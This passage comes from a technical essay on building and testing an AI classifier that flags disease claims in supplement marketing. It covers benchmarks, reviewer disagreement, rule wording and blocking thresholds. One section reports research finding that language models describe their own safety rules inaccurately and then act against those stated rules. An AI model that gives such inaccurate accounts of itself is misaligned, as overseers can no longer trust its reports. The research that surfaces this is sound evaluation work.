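| Shieldstral | Policy in the prompt, after training partly on generated examples | 71.0% | 65.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Policy in the prompt | 64.7% | 31.0% |

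The last column shows a practical weakness of models that reason before answering. At its normal setting, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b flagged 8.6% of the safe answers. Raising the threshold would normally reduce false alarms, but this model's scores cluster near 0 and 1, and many real violations score almost the same as the false alarms. A threshold high enough to remove the false alarms would also miss those violations.

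More reasoning sometimes made this worse. Ovalle and colleagues found that another prompted model, Qwen3.8-27B, caught 57.2% of harmful answers under the 5% limit at low reasoning effort and 39.5% at very high effort.

The comparison favors Iris Content Guard, because Reflection built both the classifier and the test around its own policy. The advantage disappeared on public benchmarks of users' requests. After the researchers removed items whose labels conflicted with their policy, Iris Content Guard had an average F1 of 0.941 and GLM-5.3-Flash had 0.942. GLM had helped choose which items to remove, which may have raised its score.

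The prompted models did well on a different kind of test. Calvi and colleagues wrote pairs of texts, one that fit a narrow category and one that fit only its sibling, and asked each model to judge them against the narrow category. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard scored 94.1% and Shieldstral 91.3%. Scores on the supplement rule would probably be lower, because the test's categories were designed not to overlap, and the rule has no such separation between supporting a function and relieving a symptom.

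A prompted model may also ignore the rules it receives. *SingGuard* (SingGuard Team, Ant Group, 2026) tested this by pairing each piece of content with rules that applied to it and with rules that did not. An ordinary model, Qwen3-VL-8B, was right 64.65% of the time on average. The team trained its own model, also called SingGuard, on content relabeled under edited rules, for example after adding an exemption or narrowing the scope, and it was still right only 74.15% of the time on average.

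A builder can run a similar check on the supplement specification. The classifier should label the GLP-1 line "permitted" under the first draft and "disease claim" under the revised one. If it gives the same label both times, it is relying on what it learned in training, and editing the specification further may have no effect.

A more detailed specification seems to help. Majumdar and colleagues tested models on Bluesky posts, first with only short definitions of each label and then with detailed rules and exceptions. The detailed version roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Using past decisions as examples worked about as well as using written rules (best F1 of 0.59 versus 0.60), but took over six times as long on the open models.

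Other recent work makes policy-prompted classifiers easier to use. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a small model that accepts a custom policy, with a fast mode for routine filtering and a reasoning mode that cites the categories violated. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that searches the web and drafts the policy. Its drafts were competitive with expert-written sections in several areas. A supplement seller would still need an expert to read the draft, because a web search will turn up the FDA's conflicting documents on pregnancy and blood sugar, and choosing between them is a legal decision.

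For most supplement sellers, the policy-prompted classifier is the best place to start. They have few labeled pages, the rule keeps changing for borderline claims, and a delay of a few seconds is acceptable when checking a marketing page. As reviewers correct the classifier's mistakes, they produce the labeled pages that would be needed to train a classifier later.

### A test with only good claims

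A study of health claims from official registers shows how a test set can mislead. Garg and Fetzer (2025), in *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?*, took 1,975 nutrition and health claims that British and EU regulators had authorized and translated them into 21 languages. They asked seven language models whether the available evidence supported each claim. The models were right about 97% of the time in English and about 89% in Persian.

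The English figure is evidence that the models rarely reject good claims in English, but it doesn't show whether they would reject bad ones, which a model must do to police supplement claims. Garg and Fetzer excluded every claim that was not authorized, so "supported" was always the correct answer. A program that gave that answer without reading the claim would have scored 100%. They acknowledge that the task was to recognize supported claims, not to separate authorized claims from rejected ones.

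The same models did much worse on 9,088 true and false public-health claims that journalists had checked, with error rates from about 28% to 44%. In the original collection, about 63% of the claims labeled true or false were true, so on that mix a program that always answered "true" would have beaten the weakest model. These claims were also less standardized than the register entries, so the false claims may not explain the whole drop in accuracy.

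Even a register test that included rejected claims would not be enough for the American rule. It would check only whether evidence supports a claim, and a well-supported statement can still be a disease claim.

### Building a better test set

A useful test set for the copywriting tool has several parts, and the builder should report the results for each part separately.

**Clear cases** are pages that all informed reviewers would label the same way. Half make disease claims and half are permitted. The builder should separately report the share of disease-claim pages caught and the share of permitted pages allowed, because a program that gives every page the same label will score 100% on one measure and 0% on the other.

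**Minimal pairs** are two outputs that differ in one relevant detail and need different labels. For example, "for the odd restless night" and "for when you can't sleep, night after night" test the exception for occasional problems. The builder should count a pair as correct only if both labels are right. A classifier that labels everything a disease claim gets no pairs right, and one that assigns the two labels at random gets a quarter of them right on average. Each test and each exception in the specification needs several pairs.

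The pairs should be new. The FDA's examples have been public for more than two decades, so a language model has probably seen many of them in training, and the specification itself contains some. As a similar precaution, Calvi and colleagues designed separate categories for their test and had different language models write the test examples, so that a high score could not come from remembering the training data.

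**Borderline cases** need labels from several qualified people, such as regulatory staff and food and drug lawyers. Each should label the page alone, using the specification, and name the test that decided the label. The builder should keep all the votes. If five reviewers split three to two over the blood sugar line, recording only "disease claim" would penalize a classifier for agreeing with two of them. It makes more sense to check whether the classifier sends such pages to a person.

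Majumdar and colleagues had two researchers label each Bluesky post and a third settle disagreements. The first two had a Cohen's kappa of 0.813. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If two people agree on 90% of pages and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.8. The study's kappa is reassuring, but it includes many easy posts, so agreement on the hard ones may have been lower.

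Language models can label examples more cheaply than people, but they can't fully replace them. Ovalle and colleagues compared the model-written labels in their training data with the majority view of three people. The two matched on 88% of requests and 83% of answers. If a builder tested a classifier against labels of that quality, they could not tell whether the classifier or the label was wrong when the two disagreed. The researchers sorted their test requests into four groups (clearly harmless, gray but harmless, gray but harmful, and clearly harmful), which is a good design for supplement claims too.

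**A random sample** of the tool's real output shows how the classifier will perform in use, but it measures missed violations poorly if violations are rare. Only 2.7% of the 1,000 random posts in the Bluesky study, or about 27, were unsafe. The best model found 67% of them, about 18, but with so few posts the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 50% to 85%. The difference between F1 scores of 0.59 and 0.60 on the same posts means very little. Majumdar and colleagues dealt with this by adding 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labeled, 1,000 unlabeled posts that resembled those, and 1,000 from trusted organizations to check for false alarms.

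For a supplement tool, the useful near misses are unflagged pages that resemble known disease claims. Reviewers should read these pages without knowing the classifier's output.

The builder needs more cases to detect smaller improvements. If a classifier gets 90 of 100 clear cases right, its true accuracy is probably between about 84% and 96%. With 400 cases, the range narrows to between about 87% and 93%. If a specification change raises the score by two points on 100 cases, the classifier may not have improved.

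The builder should also keep part of the test set hidden from whoever edits the specification. The ten outputs above are no longer a fair test, because three of the revisions were written to correct errors on them.

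## How far readers of a specification disagree, and how wording changes verdicts

Five qualified reviewers who read the specification carefully could still split three to two over whether "keeps blood sugar steady after meals" is a disease claim. A classifier might also label that line a disease claim one day and permitted the next. These two results can have different causes, and a builder who confuses the causes will fix the wrong problem.

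Interpretive ambiguity in a rule leads reasonable readers to apply it differently to the same case. For example, the draft specification's symptom test makes an exception for levels that are already normal. One reviewer may think a steady level after meals is obviously normal, while another wants that stated on the page. A model is sensitive to wording if its verdict changes when someone rewrites the specification without changing the meaning, for instance by moving the exceptions to the top. A model can also show run-to-run variation, labeling the same page differently under the same specification, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from its choice of words.

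| Cause | How to detect it | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run variation | Classify the same page several times | Use the majority of several runs |
| Sensitivity to wording | Reword the specification but keep its meaning | Try another model or another wording |
| Interpretive ambiguity | Have several qualified people apply the specification separately | Decide the disputed case and write the decision down |

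It makes sense to measure run-to-run variation before testing rewordings. If a model changes 7% of its labels between identical runs, it will probably change about 7% after a harmless rewording too, and the rewording is not the cause.

### Putting a number on a split

Researchers often measure disagreement with entropy. If a share *p* of a panel votes "disease claim" and the rest vote "permitted", the entropy is

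H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

For a panel of ten:

| Votes | Calculation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | No disagreement | 0 |
| 8–2 | 0.8 × 0.322 + 0.2 × 2.322 | 0.72 |
| 5–5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 | 1 |

Entropy rises steeply with the first few dissenters, so when two reviewers in ten disagree with the rest, the value is much closer to an even split than to unanimity. It is the same whether the other eight chose the right label or the wrong one.

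An average entropy of 0.72 bits over a set of pages could mean that readers split 8–2 on every page, or that they split evenly on 72% of the pages and agreed on the rest. In the second case, the disagreement is confined to a definite group of pages that someone can then decide.

### Five models and 56 rules

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, used entropy to measure how much language models disagree about written principles. They took 56 principles from the AI company Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its Claude models and rephrased each as a requirement on an AI's response. They drew 5,000 test conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between people and chatbots. Five openly available models (two Qwen, two Gemma and one Llama) then answered yes or no to whether the response complied with a rule.

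For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations tested. The most divisive rule required a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality, recognition, fair treatment, and protection against discrimination". The five models disagreed on 94% of conversations, and the average entropy was 0.81. With five votes, entropy can only be 0 (unanimous), 0.72 (4–1) or 0.97 (3–2), so somewhat more than half of the contested conversations must have split 3–2.

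Much of this disagreement may be about when the rule applies. Most chatbot users are not asking about equality. A helpful answer about spreadsheet formulas does not "clearly recognize" anyone's rights, so a literal reader could fail it, while another reader could decide the rule does not apply. He and colleagues point out that the training method Anthropic wrote these principles for does not check whether a rule applies. The supplement specification is less prone to this problem because it has a scope and a default label for pages that match no test.

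### Telling the models how to interpret

Courts face the same difficulty and partly limit it with canons of construction, conventions for interpreting legal texts. He and colleagues turned twelve interpretive approaches into short instructions, which they call interpretive constraints. One was for the model to follow the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at their purpose. Another was to serve the purpose, even if that meant departing somewhat from the literal text. The other ten came from narrower canons, such as treating an explicit list as complete or assuming that every word adds meaning.

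They tested the instructions on the five rules that had divided the models most, using all 5,000 conversations.

| Rule, shortened | Entropy with no instruction | Most helpful instruction | Entropy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize a right to equality | 0.81 | Treat lists as complete | 0.55 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | Give every word a meaning | 0.57 |
| Prefer human control | 0.64 | Treat lists as complete | 0.43 |
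| Minimize assumptions about the user | 0.59 | Follow the rule's purpose | 0.40 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | Make the parts compatible | 0.42 |

The best instruction cut entropy by a quarter to a third, which is useful but leaves a lot of disagreement. No instruction was best for every rule. An instruction not to stretch a rule to cases it doesn't address lowered entropy from 0.59 to 0.41 for the rule about assumptions, but it didn't help with the rule about human control, where entropy rose from 0.64 to 0.67.

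Restricting the permitted interpretations can increase entropy, although He and colleagues argue that it can't because fewer interpretations remain. If ten interpretations split 8–2 and a restriction leaves two on each side, entropy rises from 0.72 to 1. Their results include a milder version of this. For the rule about humanity's benefit, eleven of the twelve instructions increased entropy more on the conversations where the models had agreed than they reduced it on the others. Average entropy across all conversations still fell, because the models had initially disagreed on 86% of them.

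Where the literal and purposive instructions led to opposite verdicts, all five models tended to give the purposive verdict when given neither instruction. For a few rules, though, most models leaned toward the literal verdict.

For the supplement rule, "follow the purpose" would be a poor instruction because people dispute the purpose. Sellers say Congress wanted consumers to have more information, while the FDA emphasizes the danger of unreviewed disease claims. An instruction about how to read lists would be more useful. The revised medicine test lists terms that customers associate with drugs, but GLP-1 is the only entry. If a model treats that list as complete, it will pass a claim about the next hormone that a drug makes famous. It may catch the claim if it considers the list's purpose instead. One added sentence could specify which way the model should read the list.

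### Rewriting the rule until readers agree

The other approach, rule refinement, changes the text of the rule. Someone finds cases that divide readers, edits the rule, and checks whether the readers now agree. He and colleagues automated this for five more divisive rules. One model served as twelve readers by being prompted with each of the twelve interpretive instructions in turn, and a smaller model proposed revisions.

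They tried two methods. In the simpler one, the smaller model wrote ten revisions per round and the program kept the one with the lowest entropy. In the other, they trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for agreement among the twelve readers and for staying close to the original text. They then measured entropy on the 5,000 conversations, which they had kept out of the revision process. The best revisions reduced it sharply:

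| Original requirement | Revised requirement | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "discourage and oppose torture, slavery, cruelty" and degrading treatment | "not promote or condone" them | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| "respect everyone's privacy", property and other rights | "not infringe upon" them | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| "respect the right to freedom of thought" and related freedoms | "not contain any content that violates" it | 0.32 | 0.05 |
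| "minimize overall threats to humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm" | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| "minimize long-term risks for humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks" | 0.34 | 0.02 |

Seven people compared the old and new versions, and for each of these revisions most of them saw no substantial change in meaning. I think the first revision did change the meaning substantially. A neutral answer about medieval punishments doesn't oppose torture, so it fails the original requirement but passes the revised one. Readers probably disagree less about the revised version because its requirement is weaker.

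In a much worse example, the simpler method turned "minimize long-term risks for humanity" into a requirement to include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Readers can easily agree on whether a response contains a song. The human reviewers rejected this version, and He and colleagues conclude that people need to check the final rule.

The low scores for the revised rules come from a panel made of a single model given different instructions, so they don't show that five different models would agree on those rules. This kind of panel missed most of the disagreement between models on the equality rule. That rule divided the five models on 94% of conversations, but it caused almost no disagreement when one model applied it under different instructions (entropy of at most 0.03).

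A builder could refine the supplement specification in the same way, for example by changing the exception in the symptom test to "applies only if the page contains the words 'already normal' or an equivalent". Reviewers would probably stop disagreeing about the blood sugar line, since they could look for the words. But in 2000 the FDA accepted a similar claim without those words, so adopting the revision is also a legal choice, which the company's lawyers should make knowingly.

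### Scoring a policy by the cases it divides

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called DELTA that starts from concrete cases. Raters answer two questions about each case: whether the policy permits it and whether the policy prohibits it.

The two answers should be opposites, but sometimes they aren't. For example, if a school's policy is "students cannot use AI for their homework" and a student uses AI to quiz herself, a rater might answer that the policy neither permits nor prohibits this. DELTA scores a rater 1 for "permitted", 0 for "prohibited" and 0.5 for a mixed answer like this one. If the average over all raters is *x*, the disagreement on that case is 4*x*(1 − *x*), which is 0 for a 10–0 split, 0.64 for 8–2 and 1 for 5–5, much like entropy. The policy's score is the average disagreement over its cases.

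The measure also separates two kinds of uncertainty. If five raters answer "permitted" and five answer "prohibited", the score is 1, entirely because the raters disagree with each other. The text supports two interpretations, and someone has to choose between them. If all ten raters give mixed answers, the score is also 1, but because every rater has the same doubt, the text probably lacks a provision for the case.

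Collecting enough human answers is expensive, so Dong and colleagues also used a language model to simulate raters with opposing views. To check the simulation, they wrote 20 university speech policies and paraphrased 20 real campus controversies as cases. Thirty people, divided equally among Democrats, Republicans and independents, judged each policy. The rank correlation between the human and simulated scores was 0.48, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The simulation can therefore help choose which passages people should review first, but it is not accurate enough to replace human raters.

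Asking a model directly how ambiguous a policy was worked less well than DELTA. In a second test, the researchers wrote ten policies that should produce agreement but sounded ambiguous, and ten that should produce disagreement but sounded clear. DELTA placed all ten agreement policies at the clear end of its ranking, while the model's direct ratings put the 20 policies in nearly reverse order. The test illustrates that readers can disagree about a confidently worded policy. It is weak evidence of how often direct ratings fail in practice, because the researchers designed it to expose the weakness of such ratings.

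DELTA scores depend on the cases and raters, so two scores are comparable only if they come from the same cases and the same raters. For a supplement specification, the method for writing cases may be more useful than the score. Dong and colleagues gave a model pairs of policies and asked for cases that comply with one and violate the other. A builder could do this with the old and new versions of a specification to get a list of pages whose verdicts the edit changes.

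### Whether agreement means the rule is clear

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, object to treating disagreement as a defect to remove, as He and colleagues do. They define ambiguity collapse as a model adopting one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the human deliberation and argument that would normally settle its meaning. They argue that when models disagree about "humanity's benefit" in 85% of conversations, the rule leaves a moral choice to the model. If all the models had agreed, the choice would still be there, but people would be less likely to notice it. They think such agreement "might be more troubling" because it suggests a consensus that doesn't exist.

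A word is ambiguous, in the narrow sense, when it has several separate meanings, and vague when one meaning has a fuzzy boundary. The supplement rule has both problems. A "characteristic" symptom could be one that most patients have or one that few healthy people have, and a definition can remove that ambiguity. "Occasional" heartburn is vague, and a definition such as "less than twice a week" would remove most of the doubt only by drawing a line that the FDA did not draw.

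The objection is most persuasive when nobody has the authority to decide, as with humanity's benefit. It has less force for hot flashes, where the FDA has decided, so a model that follows the decision isn't hiding a debate. The blood sugar line falls between these cases because the FDA's documents support different answers. If ten models all labeled it "permitted", their agreement would hide an open legal question. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose one interpretation. A specification that names who made the choice and records why answers much of their concern, because other people can then challenge it.

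Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than the number of votes suggests, because models tend to make the same mistakes. A standard formula converts a panel of *k* judges, whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%). If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that a panel of ten was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, even when the vote was unanimous. Mixing model families and prompt styles did not remove the shared errors.

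*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that two different kinds of AI judge agreed with each other more than with human labels. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model grading other models tends to mark a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer.

A builder can rerun the panel with an altered specification to test whether the models apply the text or rely on their training. Even if they apply the text, their agreement doesn't show that lawyers would read it the same way, so the builder still needs human votes on borderline pages.

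### Rewording that should make no difference

A classifier that follows its specification should give the same verdicts when someone rewords the policy without changing its meaning, and its verdicts should shift in the expected direction when someone makes the policy stricter or more lenient. This property is called policy invariance. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested both requirements by having models label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe under a written policy. They did not test health claims, so the results show how policy-prompted models can fail but can't predict error rates for supplements.

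The researchers rewrote the policy in one of three ways: they changed sentence structure, replaced words with synonyms of equal force, or moved the exceptions from inside the clauses to a section at the front. Three people checked each rewrite for changes in how binding the policy was, what it covered, and its exceptions, burden of proof, default and threshold. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three people found no change in any of these.

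To measure run-to-run variation, Weng and colleagues ran each unchanged prompt three times at temperature zero and counted how often two runs disagreed. They subtracted that rate from the rate of changed verdicts, or flips, after a rewrite. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 changed about 14% of its verdicts when the exceptions moved to the front. Its runs on the unchanged prompt disagreed 5% of the time, so the rewrite accounts for about 9 percentage points.

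| Model | Disagreement between identical runs | Extra flips after equivalent rewrites | Flips from strict to lenient policy | Share of flips on clear cases after equivalent rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% | 31% |

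In the paper's detailed results, an equivalent rewrite that changed only the sentence structure had a 10.4% effect for Gemini 3 Flash. This is slightly larger than the 9.1% effect of moving exceptions for DeepSeek, which the paper gives as the largest for an equivalent rewrite.

The lenient policy covered the same risks as the strict one but used softer language, such as "should avoid" in place of "must not". Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, and all but one of those changes went from unsafe to safe, so the models do respond to a policy's content. The change in strictness also changed several times as many verdicts as a rewording did. These results don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that models react to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength".

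The last column covers cases that should have been easy. One test collection has two human labels for each record, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient standard, and the researchers called a record clear if the two matched. Between 18% and 43% of all flips happened on clear records after an equivalent rewrite. The researchers treat this share of flips as an upper bound, since moving an exception to the front might make it more prominent. Without that kind of rewrite, the range for the four smaller models was about 15% to 34%.

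GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier-scale model in the test, changed no more verdicts after equivalent rewrites than it did between identical runs. Weng and colleagues still conclude that greater capability doesn't remove the problem, because 31% of the model's flips after such rewrites were on clear cases. But if rewording caused no extra flips, those were probably ordinary run-to-run variation. I think the evidence better supports a narrower conclusion, that the larger model seems insensitive to equivalent rewording but is still somewhat unpredictable. A builder can reduce that unpredictability by running the model several times.

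Two of the findings affect how to edit a supplement specification. The draft keeps its exceptions inside the tests, and an editor might gather them in one place. The experiment doesn't show which arrangement gives more accurate verdicts, but it does show that the editor should rerun the test set after moving them. Adding irrelevant details (version numbers and review notes) to the policy also changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. People need the date beside the supplement specification's GLP-1 entry, but the classifier doesn't, so the builder could keep dates in a separate change log.

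A builder can't choose a model based on its results with one policy. When Weng and colleagues repeated the test with a second policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from being the least affected by rewording among the four smaller models to the most affected. Their policies were also simpler than many real ones, such as the FDA's supplement documents, which are long and inconsistent. *DRIP-R* (2026), which tests AI agents on ambiguous retail policies, similarly criticizes earlier benchmarks for using policies that tend to be short and unambiguous.

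Sensitivity to wording can help identify borderline pages. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a moderation system that checks each case against several paraphrases of the same policy and sends the case to human policymakers if the verdicts differ. This should find many borderline pages, but it will also flag clear pages that one model handles badly. In Weng and colleagues' test, different models' verdicts mostly flipped on different records, which suggests that the records themselves were often not the problem. A page on which several models and several people disagree is a better candidate for a new rule than one on which only a single model's verdict changes with the wording.

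### Why human reviewers disagree

Human disagreement has several causes too. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three, each with its own remedy:

- **Mistakes.** The reviewer has misunderstood the task or carried it out badly. Better training and quality control should help.
- **Unclear policy.** The wording allows more than one reading. The people responsible for the policy should clarify it.
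- **Differing values.** Reviewers understand the policy but disagree about what is harmful. They need to discuss whose view the policy should adopt, or how to accommodate several.

A majority vote produces a label in all three situations, but the label doesn't show which one occurred. Asking reviewers to explain their labels takes time, and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. So Oesterling and colleagues inferred each reviewer's rules from the labels. They listed the concepts present in each text, such as a mention of a weapon or a model changing the subject, and fitted a simple set of rules that predicted the reviewer's labels from those concepts. They could then compare the reviewers' rules.

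They applied this to 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. Some reviewers mistakenly called a conversation unsafe because the user had written something harmful, although their task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without challenging a harmful remark. Here the policy was unclear, because the instructions didn't specify whether changing the subject was enough. Groups of reviewers also disagreed. In one conversation a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature and moved on. Millennial reviewers tended to call this unsafe, while older ones were more likely to accept it.

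The method can't prove why anyone chose a label, because the fitted rules only approximate a person's reasoning. The researchers don't claim that belonging to a group causes the difference. They admit that unclear policy and differing values can be hard to separate, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values.

The same causes would affect reviewers of supplement pages. A reviewer who marks "promotes weight loss" as a disease claim because the evidence is poor has confused whether a claim is true with what kind of claim it is, and needs training. Two reviewers who disagree about "for the odd restless night" in an advertisement that shows someone awake at 3 a.m. may need a clearer exception. If they agree on what the FDA's criteria require but one thinks the company should protect shoppers who will infer more, clarifying the legal test will not settle the disagreement,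 and the company has to decide whether to be stricter than the law.

### Models' descriptions of their own rules

*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) gives builders a reason to distrust a classifier's own account of how it interprets a specification. Mittal asked four models to describe their safety rules for 45 categories of harmful request, including when they would refuse and whether there were exceptions, then tested each model's behavior in a separate conversation. The consistency score is the share of test prompts on which a model's behavior matched its stated rule.

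| Model | Consistency | Categories with no usable rule |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.80 | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.29 | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.25 | 0% |

In the most common violation, a model's stated rule was to refuse every request of some kind, but it then complied with one. DeepSeek-V3.1's stated rule was to always refuse requests for religious proselytizing, but it then wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. The most consistent model, o4-mini, often declined to describe its rules. The four models gave the same type of rule (absolute, conditional or dependent on framing) in only 5 of the 45 categories, or 11%.

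The scores may exaggerate the inconsistency. Mittal asked for precise answers, which could have pushed models toward absolute statements, and writing a post about Hinduism is arguably better behavior than refusing. Mittal also used DeepSeek-V3.1 to classify the stated rules. The paper describes it as external to the models under test, but it was one of the four. A second model agreed with 87% of its classifications. All four tested models are older.

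The audit covered rules that models attribute to themselves. A supplement classifier receives its rules in the prompt, so it might describe them more accurately. But a builder can test directly how the classifier treats "occasional" by giving it one page about occasional heartburn and another about heartburn every night.

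## How ambiguity becomes over-blocking and under-blocking

Even after a builder identifies the pages that reviewers disagree about, the classifier must still block or pass them. It has to block or pass "keeps blood sugar steady after meals" today, whatever the FDA eventually decides about the claim. The outcome for such pages depends mostly on how bad the builder thinks it is to block a lawful claim compared with passing an unlawful one.

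### Where to set the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that an output breaks the rule, C_over the cost of blocking a permitted output, and C_under the cost of passing a prohibited one. Blocking is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_over. Passing has an expected cost of *p* × C_under. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

*p* × C_under > (1 − *p*) × C_over,

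which rearranges to

*p* > C_over / (C_over + C_under).

If a wrong pass is nine times as bad as a wrong block, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) works through an example with a smaller ratio, where the two errors have weights of 1 and 3 and the threshold is 1/4.

A threshold of 0.1 causes a lot of over-blocking. The system blocks every output with a 0.2 probability of breaking the rule, though four in five of these comply with it. Blocking them still minimizes expected loss, which is 9 for passing five such outputs and 4 for blocking them. The formula assumes that the classifier's scores are calibrated, so that about one in ten outputs scoring 0.1 is prohibited.

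### What the probability means when the rule is in dispute

Sometimes the doubt is about facts. If a page includes the instruction "take it with your morning tablets", the classifier may have no information about whether the tablets treat a disease. A probability of 0.5 then means that the tablets treat a disease on half of the pages like this one, and the builder could check this by asking the sellers.

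The blood sugar line isn't missing any such fact, because the reviewers who disagree about it have all read the same words and the same FDA documents. Here 0.5 could mean that half of qualified reviewers would call the line a disease claim, that the FDA would be as likely as not to prohibit it if it ruled on it, or that the FDA has an even chance of noticing the line and objecting. The third probability is usually much lower than the second because the FDA checks so few products, and a company that uses the third in the formula is calculating its odds of getting caught.

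If "prohibited" means prohibited on the authority's reading, the formula needs the second probability. Reviewers' votes are evidence of that probability, but a three-to-two vote doesn't mean it is 0.6, since five people from one legal department may share the same bias. To calibrate the votes, the builder would need claims that reviewers had judged before the FDA ruled on them, and few such claims exist.

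Errors about a rule also come in batches. Suppose a tool has put the blood sugar line on 500 otherwise harmless pages. Because the doubt is about the rule, passing them all would let through either 0 or 500 violations. If the doubt were about separate facts on each page, the number would be about 250. The expected number is the same in both cases, but with doubt about the rule, the company can't rely on its errors averaging out. However, a single answer from the authority would settle all 500 pages.

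### An example with 10,000 outputs

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tool writes 10,000 outputs, of which 8,500 are clearly permitted, 500 are clearly prohibited and 1,000 are borderline. The authority will eventually prohibit half of the borderline outputs, but the classifier has no information showing which half. The classifier wrongly blocks 85 (1%) of the clearly permitted outputs and wrongly passes 20 (4%) of the clearly prohibited ones.

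Blocking every borderline output adds 500 wrong blocks, and passing every one adds 500 wrong passes. Each policy produces 605 errors in total. A model that made no mistakes on clear cases would remove at most 105 of them, or about 17%.

If a wrong pass has a weight of 9 and a wrong block a weight of 1, though, blocking the borderline outputs gives a total weighted error of 765, while passing them gives 4,765. The builder will therefore block them, and the ambiguity becomes over-blocking. A company that worried mainly about lost sales might reverse the weights, and the same ambiguity would become under-blocking.

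A more capable model might predict the authority's reading from earlier decisions. But if its predictions are right 70% of the time, 30% of the borderline outputs it predicts the authority will permit will turn out to be prohibited. That is still above the threshold of 0.1, so the builder would have to block them all. The builder could release these outputs only if the predictions were right more than 90% of the time.

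The two 5% figures in the example are close to the FDA's own. Before the 2000 rule, the FDA had objected to about 150 of the first 2,300 notices (6.5%). It then estimated that 4.81% of supplements with structure/function claims might need new labels, because the rule had turned claims of unclear status into disease claims. An AI tool's output could still contain a very different mix of claims from the notices that companies chose to send.

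### Adding human review

A person can also review a doubtful output, at cost *R*. If the reviewer is always right, review has the lowest expected cost when *R* is less than both *p* × C_under and (1 − *p*) × C_over. The builder should then pass outputs with *p* below *R* / C_under, block those with *p* above 1 − *R* / C_over, and send the rest to a person. If C_over is 1, C_under is 9 and *R* is 0.2, outputs with *p* between about 0.02 and 0.8 go to review.

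*Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) derives the same kind of band for decisions about patients and shows that it disappears if review is too expensive. In this example, that happens at a review cost of 0.9.

Reviewers may not have time for the whole band. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) recommends starting with the cases closest to 0.5, which makes sense if both errors are equally bad. If wrongly blocking an output has a loss of 1 and wrongly passing one has a loss of 9, reviewers should start near 0.1. An output there has an expected loss of 0.9 whether the system blocks or passes it, while blocking an output at 0.5 has an expected loss of only 0.5.

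Both papers assume that reviewers make no mistakes. That may be reasonable when a reviewer can look up a missing fact, but a reviewer of the blood sugar line has to guess what the FDA would decide. The table shows how much reviewer mistakes matter, with the cost of review included.

| Handling of the 1,000 borderline outputs | Wrong blocks | Wrong passes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block all | 585 | 20 | 765 |
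| Pass all | 85 | 520 | 4,765 |
| Review all, reviewers always right | 85 | 20 | 465 |
| Review all, reviewers right 80% of the time | 185 | 120 | 1,465 |

Reviewers who are right 80% of the time make about half as many errors as a policy of blocking everything, but their errors cost nearly twice as much in total, because 100 of them are wrong passes, which cost more than wrong blocks. To do better than blocking everything, reviewers would have to either be right more than 94% of the time or pass only the outputs they were almost sure were compliant.

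### What the two errors cost

Commenters who supported the FDA's rule shared the agency's worries about self-treatment and delayed care, and some warned of "false hopes" and wasted money. Some drug companies and patient organizations added that unreviewed disease claims would weaken the incentive for research, since a seller who can advertise a treatment without proof has less reason to pay for a trial.

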